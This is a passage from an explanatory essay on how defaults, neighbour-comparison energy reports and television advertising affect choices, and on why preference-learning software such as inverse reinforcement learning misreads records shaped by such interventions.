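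About 11–12% of new savers opted out in the latest year, up from 8–10% in the previous edition of the statistics. Opt-outs did not rise significantly when the government raised the minimum contribution from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%. But opting out also cost employees more as the minimum rose, so this doesn't necessarily show that people will accept almost any default. An employee who opted out gave up an employer contribution worth 1% of income at the 2% minimum and 3% at the 8% minimum.

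### How much more people save

Enrolling someone in a pension adds less to their savings than the participation figures suggest. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that, between 2005 and 2011, introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation (which raises an employee's contribution rate each year unless the employee objects), or both. The researchers compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after a change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

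For each employee, the researchers calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same balance by the time the employee left, after any cash withdrawals. Automatic enrolment alone raised this rate by 0.6% of income. Adding auto-escalation to a scheme that already had automatic enrolment raised it by 0.2% of income, and introducing both together raised it by 0.8%.

The average increase in saving across the nine firms was 0.6% of income. A simpler method, which extrapolates from the first year of employment and ignores withdrawals, gives 2.6%. For someone earning $50,000, the first estimate means saving an extra $300 a year and the second an extra $1,300.

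Part of the difference comes from people in the comparison group, who joined or raised their contributions on their own over time. Employees also accepted auto-escalation less often than earlier research had suggested. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third, compared with an influential earlier estimate of 85%. Many employees left their jobs before earning the right to keep all of their employer's contributions. When people changed jobs, they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

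Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run estimate assumes that people who leave will behave the same way at another firm with the same scheme. When Choi and colleagues used higher acceptance rates for auto-escalation, taken from the investment company Vanguard, the estimated effect of both policies together rose to 1.1% of income, still well below what the simple method implies.

The catching-up affects what we can infer about people's preferences, as well as estimates of their savings. Many people who had not enrolled in their first year under opt-in did so later, so they evidently wanted a pension or came to want one. Whether they were recorded as not enrolled depended partly on when the data were collected.

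### Why people stay with the default

Effort is the simplest explanation. People have to fill in a form, and may first have to read about funds and contribution rates. Choi and colleagues describe a model by Taha Choukhmane in which changing one's enrolment or contribution rate costs the equivalent of $250. Together with frequent job changes and employer contributions that employees keep only if they stay long enough, this cost explains why new employees are slow to join under opt-in and rarely leave under opt-out.

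Suppose a woman would be $100 better off in the scheme, counting everything she cares about. Under opt-in she stays out, because the effort of joining is equivalent to losing $250. Under opt-out, a colleague who would be $100 worse off in the scheme stays in, because leaving takes the same effort. In the formula from the coffee example, the default changes the effort term but not U, their tastes. Their records show only that neither would gain more than $250 by switching, leaving aside the effort.

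Filling in a form takes little effort, but procrastination can make that effort deter people as much as a much larger one would. Economists often model procrastination by assuming that people multiply the value of everything after today by a number β, which is less than 1. Suppose that joining a pension takes an hour that a worker values at $50 and brings her $80 of later benefit, and that β is 0.5. Joining today seems to her to be worth 0.5 × 80 − 50, or −$10. Joining tomorrow seems to be worth 0.5 × (80 − 50), or $15. She therefore decides to join tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation again.

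A default can also affect choices through beliefs, since an employee who knows little about pensions may take it as her employer's advice. Madrian and Shea thought this explained some of what they saw. Goldin and Reck doubt that it explains much. They point out that employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate, though they might have if they had read it as advice. This evidence is weaker for new recruits, who had less experience to rely on.

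Finally, people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and the default may determine which changes they count as losses. If an employee earning $30,000 at the American firm enrolled at 3%, her pay would fall by $900 and her pension would gain $1,350, including the firm's $450. This example assumes she gives losses double weight, and leaves out tax and the wait until retirement. Under opt-in, the lost pay counts double, so joining scores 1,350 − 2 × 900, or −450, and she stays out. Under opt-out, the lost pension money counts double, so leaving scores 900 − 2 × 1,350, or −1,800, and she stays in.

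All four explanations predict that people will stay put, so enrolment rates alone cannot show how much each one contributes.

### What software would learn from the records

Enrolment records illustrate the first route by which behavioural interventions affect learning systems, in which the data already reflect an intervention. A system that treated enrolment as evidence of preference would learn from the opt-in records that slightly more than half of the firm's employees did not want a pension, and from the opt-out records that 86% did.

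Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. The researcher represents those goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Many of these methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually pick the better option but make random mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

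For a choice between two options, the difference in value is then the natural logarithm of the odds. If all employees valued enrolment equally, the opt-out records would give a difference of ln(0.859/0.141), or about 1.8, and the opt-in records ln(0.491/0.509), or about −0.04. The first figure indicates a strong liking for pensions and the second a very slight dislike, though the employees were much the same. Collecting more records under each default would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

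If a bank trained a recommender on opt-out records, the recommender might offer long-term savings products to people who had just never filled in a form to opt out. If it were trained on opt-in records instead, it might overlook people who had been meaning to join for months. Recording which default applied to each person would help, but only if the data included people under both defaults, so that the system could compare them.

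### Finding the people the default did not move

Goldin and Reck use records from both opt-in and opt-out enrolment. Someone who enrols under opt-in has gone against the default, and so has someone who refuses under opt-out. If the employees under the two defaults are comparable, the share who enrol under opt-in estimates how many would enrol under either default, and the share who refuse under opt-out estimates how many would refuse under either.

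At the American firm, 49.1% enrolled under opt-in and 14.1% refused under opt-out. Together they make up the 63.2% of employees who would choose the same way under both defaults. The other 36.8% follow whichever default they get. Writing Y(0) for the share who enrol under opt-in and Y(1) for the share who enrol under opt-out, the share of consistent employees who prefer to enrol is:

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.491 / (0.491 + 0.141) = 0.777

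So about 78% of the consistent employees prefer to enrol. With the lower opt-in figure of 37%, about 49% of employees follow the default and 51% choose consistently. The estimated share of consistent employees who prefer to enrol is then 37/51, or about 73%. The choice of opt-in figure therefore has a large effect on the estimated size of the group that follows the default and a smaller effect on the estimated preference of the others.

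The calculation gives a proportion of employees but doesn't identify which ones, because each employee faced only one default. Someone enrolled under opt-out might have wanted a pension or might have been enrolled only because they did nothing.

It also depends on four assumptions. One is that the default does not affect which option a person prefers. This fails if unsure employees take the default as advice. A harder problem arises if people use the default as the reference point for measuring losses. If the employee in the earlier example really would feel worse about losing a pension than about never having had one, the default has changed what is best for her. Goldin and Reck treat the reference point as affecting choices but not preferences, which is a judgement about whether those feelings should count.

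The default a person faces must also be unrelated to what that person would choose. This is plausible for the American firm because the rule changed on a fixed date and the two groups were similar. The assumption would fail if, for example, employees who cared about saving had sought out firms with automatic enrolment.

The method also assumes that people who choose the same way under both defaults are choosing what they prefer. A strongly impatient employee might refuse a pension under either default and regret it later, but the method would count the refusal as a preference. Goldin and Reck estimate that most consistent employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. Impatience could explain this, but these employees may also have expected to leave within two years, before they could keep the firm's contributions. Groups with a stronger preference for enrolment tended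 to stay longer, which supports the second explanation, though impatient people may also change jobs more often.

The last assumption is that nobody deliberately goes against both defaults, enrolling only when the firm requires a form to join and refusing only when it enrols them automatically. Consistent with this assumption, participation was higher under opt-out in every group that Goldin and Reck examined, but a few people could still behave this way without it showing in the group averages.

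Even when all four assumptions hold, the calculation does not show what people who follow the default want, so the estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about their preferences.

| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | At least 35% |
| All four | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and default-followers like enrolment no more than the others do | 49% to 78% |
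| All four, and default-followers are like consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| All four, and people follow the default when they have little at stake | 69% |

The third row has some support in the data. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The last two rows give a single figure because they rely on stronger assumptions about people whose preferences nobody has observed. Most employees at the firm probably wanted the pension, but the 86% enrolled under opt-out is close to the highest estimate of that share the data allow.

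### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Goldin and Reck's method needs an assumption about when people choose well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot infer that assumption from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation. The observer sees π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

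The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the person wants, so every possible reward function fits the behaviour.

Suppose an employee stays in the pension when she is enrolled automatically and stays out when she has to sign up. She may be putting off the forms, whether or not she wants a pension. She may care only about following the default and do so perfectly, or she may hate following it but fail every time to do otherwise. Her behaviour under the two defaults fits all of these explanations. In the proof, the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

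If software acts on its guess without making assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some possible reward function makes that action at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that fully describes her behaviour needs very little extra code to add that she wants nothing, that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, or that she wants the opposite and always fails. A realistic account has to specify how strongly she procrastinates, which numbers influence her and much else, so it is probably longer.

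That last step is only probable, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it without proving it, and program length depends partly on the programming language. A further result is that every explanation has a mirror image with a program of about the same length, like the earlier chooser with preferences −U. This holds however long the realistic account is, so simplicity gives no reason to think that someone likes pensions rather than hates them.

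### What can repair the inference

People often agree when they make these judgements about each other. When a colleague forgets to claim his expenses, for example, they don't conclude that he dislikes money. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that people don't get these from observation alone. Goldin and Reck's rule that consistent choices reveal preferences is one such assumption. Designers can build similar assumptions into software, but they have to decide whose judgements to use. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals give different answers when survey questions are reordered.

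Another fix is to build known biases into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues have done this with short-sighted planning and the kind of impatience that leads to procrastination, estimating the biases and preferences together. This improves on treating all mistakes as random, as long as the biases in the model are the ones that affect the data.

New kinds of data can also help, especially data about people who follow the default. Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easy it is to decide, for instance by giving some employees a simpler form or financial counselling. They illustrate this with invented figures for customers deciding whether to let a company use their data. With complicated settings, 40% give permission when they must opt in, and 35% refuse when they must opt out. With simpler settings, those shares rise to 45% and 50%.

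The simpler settings have led another 20% of customers to choose consistently, with 5% allowing data sharing and 15% refusing it. Only a quarter of these customers want to share their data, compared with 53% (40/75) of those who were already consistent. A company that assumed the customers who followed the default were like everyone else would have overestimated how many of them wanted to share.

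This comparison provides information that no number of records under the original settings could. The analyst must still assume that a simpler form helps people choose what they want without changing what they want.

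## Home energy reports and whether the change lasts

Utilities mail home energy reports to households to get them to use less electricity or gas. Researchers have withdrawn these reports and then checked whether people kept up the new behaviour. The tax and pension researchers did not do this with their interventions, so the energy reports offer a better test of whether a nudge can change people's tastes.

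Opower, a private American company, produced the reports for utilities. By mid-2015 it was sending them to 15 million households in nine countries, according to *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016). *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) reproduces an example. The front page has a rating and a chart comparing the household's recent energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar houses. The back page shows the household's own past use and gives tips that Opower selects for each customer. For instance, a household with high summer use is more likely to get a tip about efficient air conditioners. Utilities pay for the reports mainly because state rules require them to reduce energy use.

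### The neighbour comparison and the smiling face

The idea for home energy reports came partly from an experiment by Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), described in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, then left a note on each door with the household's own daily use, the neighbourhood average and some tips. They left a second note a week later. The average is a descriptive norm, meaning information about what people commonly do.

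A descriptive norm can backfire, because people who use less energy than average may take it as permission to use more. Schultz and colleagues call this a boomerang effect. To prevent it, they drew a face on the notes to a randomly chosen half of the households, smiling for those below the average and sad for those above it. The face conveys an injunctive norm, which is information about what people approve of.

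The table shows average electricity use before the first note and in the week after it, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day.

| Household's earlier use | Note | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and smiling face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

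Schultz and colleagues conclude that showing low users only the average made them use more energy, and that adding a smiling face prevented this. But every household got a note, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without one. Some households were probably below average only because they had been away or had an unusually quiet fortnight, and their use would have risen again anyway.

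Comparing the two groups of low users avoids this problem, because the face was assigned at random. The group without a face increased its use by 0.65 kWh a day more than the group with one. Based on the published figures, this gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Over the following three weeks the gap was 0.88 kWh, about twice its standard error. The boomerang effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears from the table.

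People also seem not to notice how much their neighbours influence them. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 810 Californians, who rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason for saving energy. Yet their beliefs about what their neighbours did predicted their own behaviour better than their other beliefs about saving energy. A researcher who relied on people's stated reasons would have left the neighbour comparison out of the home energy reports.

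### After each report, and after the last one

Four of the first evaluations, including a 2011 paper by Hunt Allcott, found that the reports cut energy use by 1–2% over a year, according to *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026). That is less than half of the 4.75% that List and colleagues found for the average electricity nudge.

Allcott and Rogers studied three of Opower's oldest programmes, which covered 234,000 households. Starting in 2008 and early 2009, Opower had assigned households at random to receive reports or not. After about two years, it stopped sending reports to some 36,000 of the households receiving them, again chosen at random. One utility had meters that recorded electricity use every day, so the researchers could also see how use changed between reports.

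At first, households responded quickly and then slipped back. Each of the first four reports cut electricity use by about 0.19 kWh a day within a couple of weeks, which is roughly what a 60-watt bulb uses in three hours. The saving peaked about ten days after the report arrived. Among households on quarterly reports, it then faded fast enough to disappear in a little over three months, but the next report always arrived before that. Just before the fifth report, these households were using 0.35 kWh a day less, compared with the 0.79 they would have saved if the effects of all four reports had lasted.

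After the fourth report the jumps shrank to less than a fifth of their earlier size, but the total saving continued to grow. In the second year it was between 2% and 3% of electricity use, depending on the site.

After the reports stopped, the savings faded much more slowly than they had between the early reports. They shrank by 10–20% a year over the two to three years for which Allcott and Rogers had data. If they kept shrinking by the same amount each year, they would reach zero five to ten years after the last report. But households that kept getting reports saved 50–60% more over those two to three years of data than households whose reports had stopped.

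Utilities had typically assumed that savings ended when the reports stopped. On that assumption, two years of reports would save electricity worth $41–63 per household. Counting the savings that continued afterwards raised this to $100–149. Each report cost about $1.

Allcott and Rogers explain the early cycles by treating each report as a cue. It reminds people to turn off the lights when they leave the house, but they lose motivation after a week or two. Allcott and Rogers's model represents this as a temporary fall in how much people value using energy, which would be a change in tastes (U) in the formula from the coffee example. But the pattern they describe fits a change in attention better, because people return to their old behaviour once the reminder fades. New information explains the pattern less well, since people are unlikely to forget how to save energy within a fortnight.

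The slower fading after two years suggests that repeated reports had caused a more lasting change. Households may have bought new equipment, such as efficient light bulbs, formed a habit of switching things off, or developed a new preference for saving energy.

### Following the house instead of the person

Allcott and Rogers looked for new equipment in utilities' records of rebates and loans for energy-saving purchases. At one site, 48 per 1,000 households that received reports had used such a scheme, compared with 44 per 1,000 that did not. The difference explained less than 2% of the electricity saved. But few people claim rebates for small purchases such as light bulbs, so the records could have missed many of them.

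Brandon and colleagues found a way to measure the effect of equipment without knowing what anyone had bought. When occupants moved out, Opower stopped sending reports to the home, but the utility continued to read the meter. The occupants took their habits and tastes with them but left most equipment, such as insulation and weather strips, behind. If the homes that had received reports still used less electricity than the others after new people moved in, equipment was the likely reason.

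The researchers had data on 1.8 million homes in 38 of Opower's experiments. In 139,908 of these homes, the first occupants moved out after Opower had produced at least four reports for the home. Opower also produced reports for the comparison homes but did not post them. Before the move, the homes that received reports used 2.1% less electricity than the comparison homes. After the move they used 1.1% less, although the new occupants had not received the reports. So about 52% of the saving remained after the move.

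This estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 26% to 78%. *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gave a range of 35–55%. The effect requires little new equipment. By the researchers' figures for light bulbs, replacing about two old 60-watt bulbs per home with efficient ones would account for all the electricity saved after the move.

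The method requires that the reports did not affect who moved out, and the two groups of homes did have almost identical rates of moving. It also requires that the equipment stayed in the home. If some people took their bulbs with them, the true share due to equipment is higher than 52%.

The method also depends on the reports not affecting what kind of people moved in. If people who already used little electricity were drawn to homes with better equipment, the estimate of the equipment's savings would include savings that came from the new occupants. Brandon and colleagues think this unlikely, because buyers rarely see a home's energy bills and would hardly notice a weather strip. Differences between types of home also support their explanation. They detected no saving after the move in rented homes, where tenants have less reason to install anything. The saving was larger than average in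 homes with electric heating, where draught-proofing saves more electricity.

Brandon and colleagues attribute the other half of the effect to habit, but some of it came from the reminders themselves, because reports were still arriving before the occupants moved. In Allcott and Rogers's data, a little over a third of the saving in households that still received reports depended on the reports continuing. Subtracting that share and the half due to equipment leaves about an eighth of the saving for lasting habits and new tastes combined. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different homes and periods. The margin of error on the equipment share alone is about twice as large as the remainder, so habits and tastes might account for none of the saving or for much more than an eighth.

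Evidence from other subjects also suggests that neighbour comparisons rarely change tastes. Brandon and colleagues collected studies that measured what happened after messages of this kind stopped. A year later, an average of 65% of the effect remained for energy and water, but only 4% for charitable giving, saving money, voting and compliance with rules such as paying tax. Some of these figures are projections from shorter studies. If hearing about other people's behaviour gave people a lasting taste for doing the same, the effects on voting and giving should last too. Brandon and colleagues think the difference arises because households can buy equipment that saves energy or water, whereas no equipment keeps people giving to charity.

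To separate habit from taste, researchers would have to follow people to their new homes and get them to stop and compare, as with the woman who switched to oat milk. Brandon and colleagues could not do this because their data identified homes but not the people in them.

When people move into a home that used to receive energy reports, software that infers attitudes from meter readings would rate them as slightly keener on saving energy than their neighbours, but their lower energy use would often be due to something the previous occupants installed.

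### What households would pay for more reports

Even if the reports changed only behaviour, people might object to the influence. Allcott and Kessler tested this by asking people who had received reports for one winter how much they valued getting them for a second. The experiment involved 19,929 natural gas customers in New York State, about half of whom received up to four reports in the winter of 2014–15. The last report came with a survey offering choices between money and more reports. For example, a household that preferred four more reports and a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque alone valued the reports at $1 or more. The choices determined which households got cheques, reports or both.

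J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the published results in *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. On average, households would pay about $2.80 for another winter of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% preferred not to get them even for free.

People who dislike the reports do not necessarily cancel them. Any household at Allcott and Rogers's three sites could stop the reports by contacting the utility, and only about 2% did so over four to five years. The customers there may have differed from those in New York, but inertia probably explains much of the difference between 2% and 34%. As with pensions, a low opt-out rate is therefore poor evidence that people want what they get.

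The survey also suggests that people minded being compared with their neighbours. For some households, chosen at random, the survey included a reminder that the reports made this comparison. These households were willing to pay $0.69 less for the reports than households that got no such reminder. A reminder about the environment made no difference. Heavier energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel guilty or under pressure. So a household might value the tips while disliking the comparison, which is probably the part that changes behaviour most.

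Allcott and Kessler used these answers to estimate whether the second winter of reports did more good than harm. They calculate a net benefit to society of $0.77 per household, after subtracting about $2.10 that saving energy cost each household in money, time, comfort and unpleasant feelings. Ignoring these costs, as evaluations of energy programmes usually do, would overstate the benefit almost fourfold. In the published paper, *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019), they estimate that using an algorithm to choose who gets the reports would double the benefit. The algorithm selects the households with the greatest predicted benefit, counting both the energy saved and what the reports are worth to the households.

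Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of whether people endorse being influenced. People may refuse the reports because they dislike junk mail, or pay for them because they enjoy comparing themselves with others. If a winter of reports had given a household a new taste for saving energy, its answer afterwards would reflect that taste and could not show whether it would have agreed to the change beforehand. Asking before the first report would avoid this, but people would then be valuing something they had never seen. Allcott and Kessler trusted the answers because the households had already received the reports.

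## Television advertising and whether it changes what people want

Advertisers used psychology to change behaviour long before governments set up teams to do the same. The American psychologist John B. Watson founded behaviourism, which studies observable behaviour and how to predict and influence it. He lost his university post in 1920, joined the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson and was a vice-president by 1924. According to *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024), marketers first used behaviourism to build brand loyalty, and began using it to decide whom to target only towards the end of the twentieth century.

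By the 1950s agencies were also hiring researchers who used long interviews and ideas from psychoanalysis to look for hidden motives behind purchases. The journalist Vance Packard described their work in his 1957 bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* and warned that advertisers were learning to influence people without their knowing it. Much of his evidence came from researchers and advertisers who had services to sell. In the same year the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data to support this.

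### Galbraith, Hayek and the origin of wants

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that economists can't defend production on the grounds that it satisfies people's wants, as they usually do, if production also creates those wants. He called this dependence of wants on production the "dependence effect". Production can create wants passively, when people want what their neighbours have, or actively, through advertising.

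Galbraith imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts or kitchenware. It would be reasonable to help him find the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith also thought that wants created by advertising could not be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that goods have no value if people would not want them without persuasion.

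Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, replied to Galbraith in 1961 in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought that only food, shelter and sex were probably innate. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. He argued that Galbraith's reasoning would make literature worthless, since nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature.

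Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not determine its importance. However, his example of literature does not restore the argument that Galbraith attacked. If a company creates a want and then satisfies it, the sale alone is poor evidence that the buyer is better off, so there has to be some other reason to value the result. For literature there is one, because most people who have learned to enjoy novels are glad they did. Being glad to have a preference is a meta-preference in Franklin and colleagues' sense, and sales figures do not measure it.

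Hayek and Galbraith also disagreed about the facts. Hayek accepted that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought they could not, because each producer competes with all the others and other consumers' example influences people more than any advertiser does. But Galbraith's claim was about the combined effect of all advertising, and he thought individual sellers might one day drown each other out. Evidence that individual campaigns have weak effects would therefore support Hayek's view of the single producer without refuting Galbraith.

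### Three accounts of how advertising works

*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) reviews economists' three main accounts of why advertising raises sales. The formula from the coffee example helps to tell them apart.

On the informative account, people learn from an advertisement that a product exists, what it costs or what it does. This changes which products they consider, or their beliefs, P(s). On the persuasive account, the advertisement changes their tastes, U.

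Becker and Murphy proposed the third account in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993). It treats an advertisement and the product as complements, which are goods that increase demand for each other, such as printers and ink. A pair of trainers may be worth more to a buyer if an advertisement has linked them with a basketball star. The buyer's satisfaction, written U(x, A), then depends on both the quantity of the product, x, and the quantity of advertising, A. More advertising raises the value of another pair of trainers, but the function U, which represents the buyer's preferences, stays the same. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker complained that economists had thought preferences "either too stable or too easily manipulated".

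An advertisement can be a complement without being pleasant. As Quiggin (2006) points out in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, making people discontented with what they already own also increases demand. He draws a test from the model: people will pay for advertising they value, but someone has to pay or force them to watch advertising they dislike. Television companies provide programmes in return for attention to commercials, which suggests that most viewers would rather not have the commercials.

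Sales data alone often cannot show which of the three accounts is correct. A woman who switches from the supermarket's own cola to an advertised one may have learned that it contains less sugar, come to like the taste more, or enjoy drinking it because the advertisement makes her feel fashionable. If she learned something true, she has made a better choice by her own standards, but if her tastes have changed, it is unclear whether to judge the purchase by her old tastes or her new ones.

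If advertising mainly informs people, it should have most effect on those who have not tried the product. The economist Daniel Ackerberg found this pattern in 2001 for a new Yoplait yoghurt, whose advertisements influenced first-time buyers much more than experienced ones. In 2015 Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found that pharmacists chose a national brand of headache remedy over the shop's own version only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. This suggests that many people pay extra for a brand because they mistakenly believe it is better, and that knowledge corrects the mistake.

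The complementary account is harder to test. The Marketing Society cites a finding that people pay more attention to advertisements for a car after they have bought it. Becker and Murphy explain this by saying that owning the car makes its advertisements more valuable, but buyers may also pay attention because they want reassurance that they chose well. A more basic problem is that the advertising variable A can include every advertisement a person has ever seen, so any change in taste that advertising causes can be redescribed as a fixed taste for products combined with past advertising. To that extent, the dispute over whether advertising changes preferences is about how to define preferences.

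### How repetition and association could change liking

Psychologists have studied two processes by which advertising might make people like a product more without telling them anything about it.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. In 1968 Robert Zajonc presented people with invented words, made-up written characters and photographs of faces between zero and 25 times. People generally rated an item more favourably the more often they had seen it. In 1989 Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. Later work found that liking rises over the first exposures but can fall after many. Most of the experiments used unfamiliar items, so they are a better guide to new brands than to familiar ones such as Coca-Cola.

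Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something, caused by pairing it with something they already like or dislike. In a 1982 experiment, Gerald Gorn showed students a coloured pen while playing music. When they liked the music, 79% later chose a pen of that colour, compared with 30% when they disliked it. Kellaris and Cox failed to reproduce this in 1989. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues pooled the literature on evaluative conditioning in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, with much larger effects among people who had noticed the pairing. In 2021 a group of laboratories repeated an influential experiment that had seemed to show conditioning without awareness. They found only a very small effect, which disappeared under stricter definitions of "unaware".

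Conditioning is therefore fairly reliable when people notice the pairing, and much less so when they don't. That counts against Packard's account of influence below awareness, though people can notice a pairing without realising that it has affected them. As with nudges, the pooled averages for both processes may be too high, since they come mostly from published experiments. Most of these experiments measured liking within minutes or days, in a laboratory with no competing brands, so they show that advertising could change tastes but not how much it does.

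### What 288 brands gained from television advertising

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) measured how advertising affected sales of 288 American brands of groceries and other household goods, most of them long established. They matched weekly sales in 12,671 shops between 2010 and 2014 to the advertisements people in each local television market had seen.

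The main difficulty is that companies advertise more where and when they expect to sell more. Shapiro and colleagues removed each shop's usual level of sales, the seasonal pattern and national month-to-month changes. They argue that the remaining differences in advertising are close to random. Companies buy up to 80% of television advertising well in advance, often in bulk, so the week in which a particular city sees an advertisement depends partly on which slots are free or cheap. As a check, they compared shops in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market boundary and got almost the same results.

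Advertising can affect sales after it has aired, so they calculated an "advertising stock" for each week t:

A(t) = a(t) + 0.9 × a(t−1) + 0.9² × a(t−2) + …

Here a(t) is the amount of advertising people saw in week t, and the sum goes back 52 weeks. An advertisement loses half its weight in a little under seven weeks. They then estimated β in the equation

log(sales) = β × log(1 + A) + other factors.

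β is approximately the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. For the median brand it was 0.014. Doubling the brand's advertising would multiply its sales by about 2^0.014, or 1.0098, which is a rise of roughly 1%. The average elasticity was 0.023, which implies a rise of 1.6%. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

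Before the researchers adjusted for place and time, the median elasticity was 0.030, so more than half of the apparent effect came from companies advertising where and when people were going to buy more anyway. Software trained to predict sales from advertising records would be likely to attribute those purchases to the advertisements too.

Earlier reviews of published research had reported average long-run elasticities above 0.15, which would mean that doubling advertising raises sales by at least 11%. Selective publication may explain part of the difference. Experiments in the 1980s offer a more trustworthy comparison, because researchers randomly varied the advertisements that cable television households saw. Leonard Lodish and colleagues reported that the average elasticity for established products in those experiments was 0.05, more than twice the newer average. At that elasticity, doubling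 advertising raises sales by 3.5%, which is still a small effect.

Most of the companies were spending too much. Shapiro and colleagues compared the profit from a typical week's advertising with the profit from running none that week, and found that more than 80% of brands lost money on the advertising. If a company makes 30 cents before advertising costs on each dollar shoppers spend, the median return was −88%, so the median brand recovered only 12 cents of every dollar it spent on advertisements.

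The median brand spent $10.5 million a year on television advertising, and median sales were $341 million. By a rough calculation, a brand at both medians that doubled its advertising would add about $3.3 million in sales and $1 million in profit, before subtracting the extra $10.5 million spent on advertising.

It is less clear whether brands would be better off not advertising at all. About a third seemed to profit from their full schedule, but for 58% the estimates were too imprecise to show whether it made or lost money. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that companies overspend partly because managers start out overestimating how well advertising works, and partly because they could lose their jobs if they proved a campaign unprofitable. Some experiments with online advertising have also found weak returns.

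These results support Hayek's view of the individual producer. A company with an established brand can double its television advertising and hardly change what people buy.

### Brand preferences that survive a move

Brand loyalty can nevertheless be strong and long-lasting. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved between states. They asked members of about 38,000 households, whose grocery purchases the research company Nielsen was already recording, where they had lived before. Many brands sell much better in some states than in others. People who move find the same shops, prices and current advertising as lifelong residents of their new state, so if they still buy different brands, the difference probably comes from their past.

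When people moved to another state, about 60% of the gap between their old state's buying pattern and their new state's closed immediately. The rest took more than 20 years to halve, and Bronnenberg and colleagues could still detect it 50 years after a move.

Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of the market in one state and 40% in another. People who move from the first to the second would on average give the brand about 48% of their purchases soon after arriving, and about 44% two decades later. The immediate drop reflects the new setting, including prices, availability and local advertising. The initial 8-point gap between movers and the new state's 40% reflects preferences they brought with them. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that such brand preferences explain 40% of the geographical variation in market shares.

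The comparison nearly meets the earlier test for a change in tastes, because movers and their neighbours have the same options and still choose differently. It does not fully rule out other explanations, since a mover may pick up a familiar packet without thinking, or believe it is better because she has never tried its rival. But inattention alone is not a very convincing explanation for a preference still visible after several decades.

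The gap also can't be credited to advertising alone, because a person's past in a state includes what her parents bought and her friends served, as well as what she saw on television. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that past experience mattered more in heavily advertised categories. This fits the idea that advertising helps form brand preferences, but companies may also advertise more in markets where customers are likely to stay loyal.

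### Why a small measured effect may miss a larger influence

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Shapiro and colleagues removed each shop's usual level of sales, which also removed any loyalty that had built up there before 2010. If decades of advertising had made people in Ohio fond of a particular coffee, that fondness would be part of the usual level. They also did not count an advertisement's effects after a year.

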